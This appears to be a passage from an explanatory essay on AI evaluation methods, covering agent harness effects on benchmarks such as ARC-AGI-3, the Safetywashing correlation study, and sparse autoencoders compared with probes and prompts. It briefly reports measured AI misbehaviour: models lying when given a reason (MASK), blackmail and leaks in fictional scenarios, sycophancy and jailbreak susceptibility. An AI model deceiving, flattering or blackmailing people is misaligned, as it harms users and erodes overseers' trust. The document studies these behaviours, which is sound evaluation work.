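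Two years later, many of the same researchers extended this approach to nine agent benchmarks and nine models in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). Their 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000. The most expensive model they tested was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Raising a model's reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 cases.

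On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The ninefold cost gap reflects both the model and the harness. On the leaderboard, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either harness for every model would have favoured one company's models.

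On this leaderboard, the researchers also compared their simpler, general-purpose harness with harnesses built for particular tests. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues start every frontier at zero accuracy and zero cost, because a user can always choose not to run an agent. One of their nine benchmarks is the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing scored 38 percent in Zhu and colleagues' tests. If the tasks are the same, that benchmark's frontier should start at 38 percent, and any model that scores less costs money to do worse than an agent that does nothing.

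### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the goal and rules by experimenting. The score measures how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with people, so a score of 62.7 percent does not mean the model completed 62.7 percent of the games. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

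ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives the information it needs to play and writes its own notes, which the harness carries forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the reasoning that the model produces before each action, although ARC Prize cannot read that reasoning. It also uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work.

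ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
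| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning levels. When both harnesses ran at the same level, Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher than Standard at maximum effort and 80 points higher at low effort. Every Provider Adapter run was also cheaper than the cheapest Standard run, so no Standard result is on the cost frontier. The more elaborate harness therefore scored higher and cost less on ARC-AGI-3, whereas the simple agents on HumanEval had matched the elaborate ones for less money.

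The rise from 17.5 to 35.2 percent when reasoning is switched off looks odd. A model without private reasoning may write more of its reasoning in notes that the Standard harness keeps. The increase could also be due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

### The dispute over the plain harness

OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's plain harness in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol's context still included a record of its recent moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its own products. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score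 on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends comparing models on tests that use these settings.

OpenAI was right that the plain harness understated what its models could do. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later found an even larger effect.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like comparison because every provider's model gets the same interface. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, all test-takers, human or AI, should follow the same procedure so that none has extra information.

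That principle supports using the Standard harness to compare models with each other, but less clearly to compare them with people. A human player remembers the reasoning behind her previous moves, so letting a model retain its reasoning arguably makes its situation more like hers. Giving the model a tool for running code would make its situation less like hers, since the human testers had no such tool.

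According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared an AGI era based on the 99.9 percent score. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games are also much more limited than the real world.

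Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol got its score with the Standard harness. The Next Web made the same comparison and later corrected it to 62.7 against 7.8. The table below adds results with more elaborate harnesses. These results do not all come from the same games or harness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is a claim Strands Agents made in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* while promoting its own agent software.

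| Model | Standard harness | More elaborate harness | Who ran the elaborate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

Astra scores eight times as high as Sol in the first column and 2.6 times as high in the second. Comparing Astra's score in one column with Sol's in the other gives a factor of almost 13, which exaggerates the improvement.

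The table also shows that two models can differ more with a plain harness than with elaborate ones. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 with the plain harness. With elaborate harnesses, if the claim for Opus 5 is correct, both models are at the top of the scale and practically tied. An evaluator who used only elaborate harnesses would learn that both systems can finish the games, but not which model needs more help.

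Extra machinery does not always help, even on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) found that one prize-winning entry in a public contest on the benchmark had its best run with all its extra machinery turned off.

### Harness effects on SWE-bench Verified

The choice of harness also affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems long used to compare coding models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of both models with three harnesses. Scores range from about 55 to 72 percent, so the harness alone can account for most of the gap between the highest and lowest results.

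For comparison, Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no tools. Scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. The harness matters more for agents because it determines their tools as well as the wording of the task.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls it flawed. But contamination would tend to raise a model's score with every harness, so it does not obviously explain the score gaps between harnesses.

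Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Customising a harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult, and developers may tune it to the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which uses a harder successor to SWE-bench, gives every model the same harness, with a command line and no specialised tools.

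A standard harness can still be unfair if it suits some models better than others, as the two web harnesses did on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Evaluators can check for this by running at least two models with at least two harnesses. If the same model leads with every harness, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of harness, though the size of the lead still may.

### An agent that may only tune

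Another kind of simple agent uses the same model and budget as the elaborate one but is allowed to do less. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve the best published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks, from forecasting forest carbon to identifying molecules. Each agent had eight powerful graphics processors for 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the published results by an average of 10.4 percent.

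The researchers tested whether the agent had done more than adjust hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Software for searching through such settings has existed for years. They ran a restricted version on six benchmarks, in which the agent could tune the existing settings with standard search methods but could not change the model's architecture, training objective or any other part of its structure.

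| Benchmark | Had the original developers tuned the model? | Improvement by unrestricted agent (mean of four runs) | Improvement by tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
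| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone recovered nearly half of the agent's improvement on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, but only about a tenth on the three benchmarks with the largest gains, so it can't explain those gains. The improvement on ATAT is too small to estimate tuning's share.

DART-Eval and TIDMAD are also the only two of the six benchmarks where the original developers had not tuned their model, so a search had more room to improve it. The starting model was also untuned on eight of the 14 benchmarks where the researchers did not run this comparison, so tuning may account for a larger share of the gains there than the six results suggest.

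Even with tuning ruled out, the agent's gains may not reflect scientific insight. On Mars-Bench, much of its gain came from replacing one well-known object detector with another. On PFDelta, it found a less obvious change to the training objective in two of four runs, and its improvement ranged from 29 to 65 percent. Zhong and colleagues conclude that nearly all the gains across the 20 benchmarks came from routine engineering. A restricted agent that could also swap in standard components would be a harder baseline to beat. Zhong and colleagues did not compare the agents with human researchers, which they acknowledge is the main gap in their evaluation.

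### Fair comparison or lower bound

Comparing an elaborate agent with a simple one can show whether the elaborate agent's extra parts help. For the comparison to be fair, both agents should use the same model, have the same information and cost about the same, and someone should have made a reasonable effort to get the simple one working. Warming and the GPT-4 version of LDB meet these conditions, except that warming costs less, which strengthens the case for warming. Both use GPT-4 and can run the example tests. The tuning-only agent also meets the conditions, so the difference between its results and the unrestricted agent's is a reasonable estimate of how much the freedom to make other changes helped.

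A plain harness is also a fair way to compare two models if it holds them back about equally. Using the same harness for both doesn't guarantee this, because a harness that discards private reasoning hurts a model that depends on that reasoning far more than one that hardly uses it.

A simple agent's score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Astra's 62.7 percent showed that the model could play at least that well, and it played far better with ARC Prize's second harness. An evaluator who had seen only the first result could not have concluded that the remaining 37 points were beyond the model's ability. Retry's 92.0 percent on HumanEval was also only a lower bound for GPT-4, since warming scored 93.2 percent with the same model, mostly by changing one setting.

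An elaborate agent's score is also a lower bound, because someone may always find a better harness, but it's a higher bound than a simple agent's score and so more useful for judging what a system might do after release. The bound is valid only if the score was obtained legitimately. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all their results from one τ-bench agent, which came with the benchmark's official code, because its prompt contained examples from the test.

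## Safety benchmarks compared with general capability

Safety benchmarks are usually meant to measure something other than general ability, such as honesty, fairness or resistance to misuse. If more capable models reliably score higher on one, a developer can raise the score by training a larger model and then present the rise as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this practice. The paper compares models' scores on dozens of safety benchmarks with their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, to find out how many of the benchmarks could be misused in this way.

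The ordinary tests act as a companion task, but this comparison needs a whole group of models instead of one.

### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

The researchers started with 12 well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K, tests of common sense and medical knowledge, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. They then combined each model's rescaled scores, z, into one capability score:

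C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights, w, come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out most. A benchmark gets a large weight if it rises and falls with the others. Among chat models, this weighted sum captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. One of the researchers expected a plain average to give very similar results, according to the discussion below the team's post about the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*.

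The team did this separately for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. All had openly available weights, and the chat models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. They then arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, and calculated each one's Spearman rank correlation with the capability score. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

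For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

### From reading tests to hazardous biology

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. The table gives examples from across the range, for chat models.

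| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
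| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resists prompts that another model wrote to defeat its safeguards | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Gets more questions about hazardous biology wrong | −0.88 |

More capable models looked less safe on the last four. The sycophancy result was nearly the same for base models, at −0.66, so chat training alone doesn't explain it.

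WMDP's design almost guarantees a negative correlation with capability, because knowing more biology lowers the score. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since training a larger model makes the result worse. But its correlation with capability (−0.88) is about as strong as QuALITY's (0.89). A developer could improve its WMDP score by releasing a weaker model, and a model that knew no biology would get one of the best scores.

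Safety benchmarks with similar aims can have very different correlations with capability. AdvGLUE is meant to test robustness by adding typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to questions from an older language test. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, against 0.62 for the original questions, so these changes did not separate robustness from capability. Jailbreak tests also measure resistance to hostile input, but their correlations were negative.

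Even the choice of formula can matter. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of two terms:

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

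Here c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. A lower score is better. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is 0 for each. The second term is 0.24 for the 60 percent model and 0.09 for the 90 percent model, which looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate.

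### What a rank correlation of 0.9 means

Suppose five models take a capability test and two safety benchmarks, X and Y, with these invented results:

| Model | Capability | Safety on X | Safety on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| D | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 63 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

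where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On both safety benchmarks, D and E trade places and the other models keep their ranks. The squared differences therefore add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The more capable model also has the higher safety score in nine of the ten pairs, so ranking the models by capability alone nearly reproduces the safety ranking.

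But the correlation doesn't measure how much of the difference in safety comes with capability. On X, safety rises fairly steadily with capability. On Y, the least and most capable models are only 3 points apart, while D scores 32 points higher than E, which is more capable. Whatever D's developer did seems to matter far more than capability. The ordinary correlation coefficient, which accounts for the size of the gaps, is 0.90 for X and 0.42 for Y.

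One of the researchers conceded a similar point in a comment below their post, saying that if a benchmark's scores vary little between models, the effect of targeted safety work may still be noticeable, even when those scores correlate strongly with capability.

A correlation of 0.9 also does not show that any of the models is safe, since the ranks would be the same if the five safety scores ran from 1 to 5 percent. With only five models, the correlation could also be due to chance. Five of the 120 possible orders give at least 0.9, so about one in 24 unrelated benchmarks would reach it. With 26 models, chance is not a plausible explanation for such a high value.

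### The recommendation to report it

Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety evaluations be published with their correlation to capability. They also want designers to look for safety properties that don't correlate with capability, and developers to stop claiming safety progress based on benchmarks that correlate with it. They argue that a problem that shrinks as models improve will probably shrink without help from safety researchers, who should spend their limited time on problems that persist or get worse.

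A simpler remedy would be to agree on how each benchmark should be used, for instance only to compare safety methods on the same model. The researchers doubt that such norms hold. BBQ, a test of social bias, contrasts its ambiguous questions with ones whose context makes the answer clear. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the clear questions as a safety metric, although these scores have a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

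The advice covers benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. According to the team's post, it does not cover diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

### Correlated is not the same as identical

Ren and colleagues go further than their data support when they interpret a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability instead of a distinct safety property. A reader of their post objected that more capable models may also be newer and have had more safety training, which would make both scores rise together even if neither depended on the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show a causal or intrinsic connection.

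A threshold for correlation with capability is a poor guide to what a benchmark measures, as the study's own figures show. MATH, a set of competition problems, is one of the 12 tests that make up the capability score, and its correlation with that score is 0.62. ETHICS and TruthfulQA both have higher correlations, but this does not make them better tests of mathematics or reasoning.

Accuracy on QuALITY tracks general ability, which is unsurprising for a reading test. However, researchers use QuALITY and the science test GPQA in experiments on how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. These experiments test whether supervision works, which a model's accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

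A low correlation with general capability does not guarantee construct validity either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero.

### The choice of models

Some of the correlations differ greatly between the study's two groups of models. For CrowS-Pairs, the correlation is 0.29 among chat models and −0.32 among base models. For resistance to jailbreaks written by people, it is −0.31 among chat models and −0.79 among base models. Someone who wanted a low correlation for a new benchmark could get one by choosing which models to include.

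The relationship can also change over time. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, but the trend later reversed with still larger models. The team suggests in its post that sycophancy may follow the same pattern.

There seem to be few replications. The closest is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which examined four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled harmless correlated at 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. A measure that also credited models for identifying unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU across the same 20 models.

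They also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44 with 21 models and −0.16 with 40, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true value may not have changed. Among models from the same developer, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14. This is a reason to calculate the correlation within families of similar models, as one of the *Safetywashing* researchers had suggested.

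The same study shows why a capability score can't replace a trivial agent. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. Readers couldn't learn this from F1's correlation with MMLU, which is 0.76.

### Properties that matter even if they track capability

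A safety property can improve with capability and still be important. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, their users are safer, even if the improvement came from a larger training run. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it gives dangerous answers. The correlation between safety scores and capability instead helps people decide where to direct safety research.

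Evaluators would expect scores on dangerous-capability benchmarks to track general capability closely. WMDP would be a poor indicator of hazardous knowledge if more capable models did not tend to score higher on it.

### Honesty, and safety through inability

Some later work has used the idea to build new tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It asks a model about a fact in neutral terms to establish the model's belief, and separately gives the model a reason to state something false. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

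So larger models knew more but were not more honest. Part of the negative correlation may still come from ability, because a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot be counted as lying about it. This could make small models with little knowledge look more honest than they are.

Other comparisons suggest that ability leaves much of the variation in honesty unexplained. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar accuracy (86 and 85 percent) but different honesty scores (69 and 94 percent). In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by the Dutch government, GPT-5 scored highest on factuality and lowest on honesty.

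Researchers have also reused the original results without repeating the analysis. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) takes nine "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks from the study's data and code. Sycophancy is among them, despite its correlation of −0.67. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues cite the finding as a reason to measure how much a model helps people cause harm.

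Evaluators can separate safety from inability more directly when a test records individual actions. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight phone-operating agents in hundreds of risky moments, such as when a payment page appears although the user has only asked to download a song. They sorted each response into a safe action, an unsafe action or a failure to do anything relevant. Performance on ordinary phone tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with how often an agent did anything relevant, but only 0.24 with how often those relevant actions were safe. The 0.24 figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight agents.

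The weakest agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5 percent of cases. It took the safe action in only 19.0 percent of cases and did nothing relevant in 71.5 percent.

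## AxBench: prompts and linear probes beside sparse autoencoders

A model's answers may not reveal everything a safety evaluator needs to know. For example, a model might favour one country's interests in policy discussions but deny it when asked. Some researchers therefore study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They hope to detect concepts that the answer doesn't mention, or to change the model's behaviour by changing those numbers.

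Sparse autoencoders are among the most popular tools for detecting concepts in a language model and controlling what it writes. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of separate features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods and found that a plain prompt was far better at controlling what the model wrote, and that averages of activations were better at detecting concepts.

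### From averages to autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Google's Gemma-2-2B. A single number usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers that rises when the concept is present.

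The *difference-in-means* method finds a direction by subtraction. Researchers collect texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations in each group, and take

w = (mean with the concept) − (mean without it)

To detect a concept in a new text, researchers multiply each number in an activation h by the matching number in the concept's direction w and add up the results. A high total suggests that the concept is present. To steer the model, they add αw to h while the model is writing, where α sets the strength. For example, researchers have found a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests.

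A *linear probe* works the same way, except that w comes from a classifier trained to separate the two groups of texts. The direction that separates them best may be poor for steering. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is random noise that averages zero. Difference-in-means gives w = (1, 0), so its detection score is c + n, which is noisy. A probe can learn w = (1, −1), which gives exactly c. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second number, which doesn't depend on the concept.

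A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labelled texts. It converts an activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Researchers train it to minimise

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

The second term pushes the numbers in z towards zero, and λ controls how strongly. Each position in z is called a latent. Any one text involves only a few of a huge number of possible concepts, so researchers hope that each latent will represent one concept. A language model then labels each latent by reading texts that activate it strongly. Each latent also has its own direction, which researchers can use for steering.

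### How AxBench tested detection and steering

Wu and colleagues studied two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from the labels of GemmaScope, an existing set of autoencoders for these models. If anything, this choice should favour the autoencoders, because every concept was the label of one of their latents.

GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included each concept, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as examples without it. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate.

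In the detection test, each method scored about 72 new texts per concept. Some of these texts used a word related to the concept in a different sense, to expose methods that detect only the word. Each method's result is the probability that it scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (a), for relevance to the instruction (b) and for fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

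3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The overall score is 0 if any of its three component scores is 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each method that edits activations, chose the best one on half the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

The prompt baseline for detection asks a language model whether the concept is present. For steering, a language model writes a prompt about the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction. These are the averages across the models and layers:

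| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT, the best of three kinds) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
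| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoder's stayed at about 0.17. Chat models learn to follow instructions, so they can easily mention a concept when asked. Wu and colleagues note that jailbreaks can defeat prompts, which is one reason to want other methods of control. The steering test included no such attacks, so prompting's high score doesn't show that it would hold up against a hostile user.

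The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but was worse than the sparse autoencoder at steering.

Much of the autoencoder's trouble with detection came from the automatic labels on its latents. AxBench acknowledges that these labels tend to describe single words and miss abstract concepts. Using the training examples to choose a latent instead raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90 percent of the gap to difference-in-means, but it did not improve steering.

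The word counter scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. It picks up statistical patterns in AI-written text, much as the one-sentence classifiers picked up patterns in crowd workers' writing. Difference-in-means has a floor-corrected score S of 88 percent if the floor is guessing, but 33 percent if the floor is the word counter. The detection test is therefore weak evidence of how well a method reads a model's internal activity. Since GPT-4o-mini wrote the concept into each positive example, the test also can't show whether a method would detect a concept that is represented in the model's activations but absent from the text.

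Sparse autoencoders can also be combined with simpler methods. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to amplify the most relevant features before calculating a direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average success rate of difference-in-means from 19 to 26 percent across six concepts, including sycophancy. Part of the gain may come from extra tuning, because the autoencoder version had two more settings, with 35 combinations to try. Zhao and colleagues did not compare either version with a prompt.

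### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the main independent comparison on detection. It covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. Some tasks require knowledge that isn't in the text, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding a probe trained on a sparse autoencoder's latents would help someone who already had five standard classifiers. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. This prevents a method from looking good just because it was selected for lucky test results.

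With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when the method that scores best on validation data does worse on test data. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, where a ready-made set of meaningful features might make up for poor data. They tried as few as two training examples, very uneven classes and wrong labels, but found no average improvement in any case.

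Autoencoder probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent responded to the English phrase "living room" more than to the idea of a living room. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset by combining information from all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets. The autoencoder probes outperformed baselines that used only the last token 19.6 percent of the time. This figure fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines also combined tokens in a suitable way, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

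### Random networks and random autoencoders

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how easily people or language models can interpret its latents. In one such test, a language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to predict where it will be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features consistently beat its baselines on this kind of test. A high score may seem to show that the autoencoder has found concepts the model under study learned in training.

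Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training autoencoders on Pythia language models whose learned parameters they had replaced with random numbers. The latents' interpretability scores were often similar to those from the trained models, especially for larger models. As a further control, they gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

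The control suggests an explanation. Even in a random network, the same word starts out as the same list of numbers each time, so a latent can respond to one particular word. A language model can easily describe such a latent, even though the latent reveals nothing about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range, especially in later layers. The trained networks therefore contained something more, which the interpretability score did not reflect.

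Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They report that partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

These close results partly depend on a version whose directions start random but can each turn by up to 37 degrees during training, while the rest of the autoencoder learns freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Factual editing also got worse, at about 0.6 against 0.73. Concept detection was still as good as with full training at one of the settings they tried, at 0.70. Among tens of thousands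 of random latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

### Concepts that nobody named in advance

Difference-in-means, probes and prompts all require someone to specify the concept to look for. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders have repeatedly done worse than these methods because AxBench and the 113 datasets supply that concept. Autoencoders should have an advantage when the task is to find the concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher had not thought to test.

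They do not dispute the negative results and give a reason to expect them. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses the original has more information available.

Their main evidence is a study by Movva and colleagues on generating hypotheses from collections of text, such as news headlines with data on reader engagement. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts, selected latents that predicted engagement, and used a language model's description of each latent as a hypothesis about what attracts readers. They compared this method with the same procedure without the autoencoder, with asking a language model for hypotheses directly, and with older methods based on topics or word sequences. The autoencoder method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters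 found them more helpful.

This comparison fairly tests the question that Peng and colleagues raise, and a simple prompt was among the methods that lost. Mistakes in an autoencoder's features also do less damage here than in AxBench. Once the researcher has put a hypothesis into words, she can test it by labeling the headlines directly, without relying on the latent. The random-network results are therefore less worrying for discovery too, since a hypothesis drawn from a useless latent should fail that test.

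Movva and colleagues used the same approach to look for features that predict which of two AI responses people prefer. They found that people favoured toxic responses in some data, so training a model on those preferences might make it more toxic.

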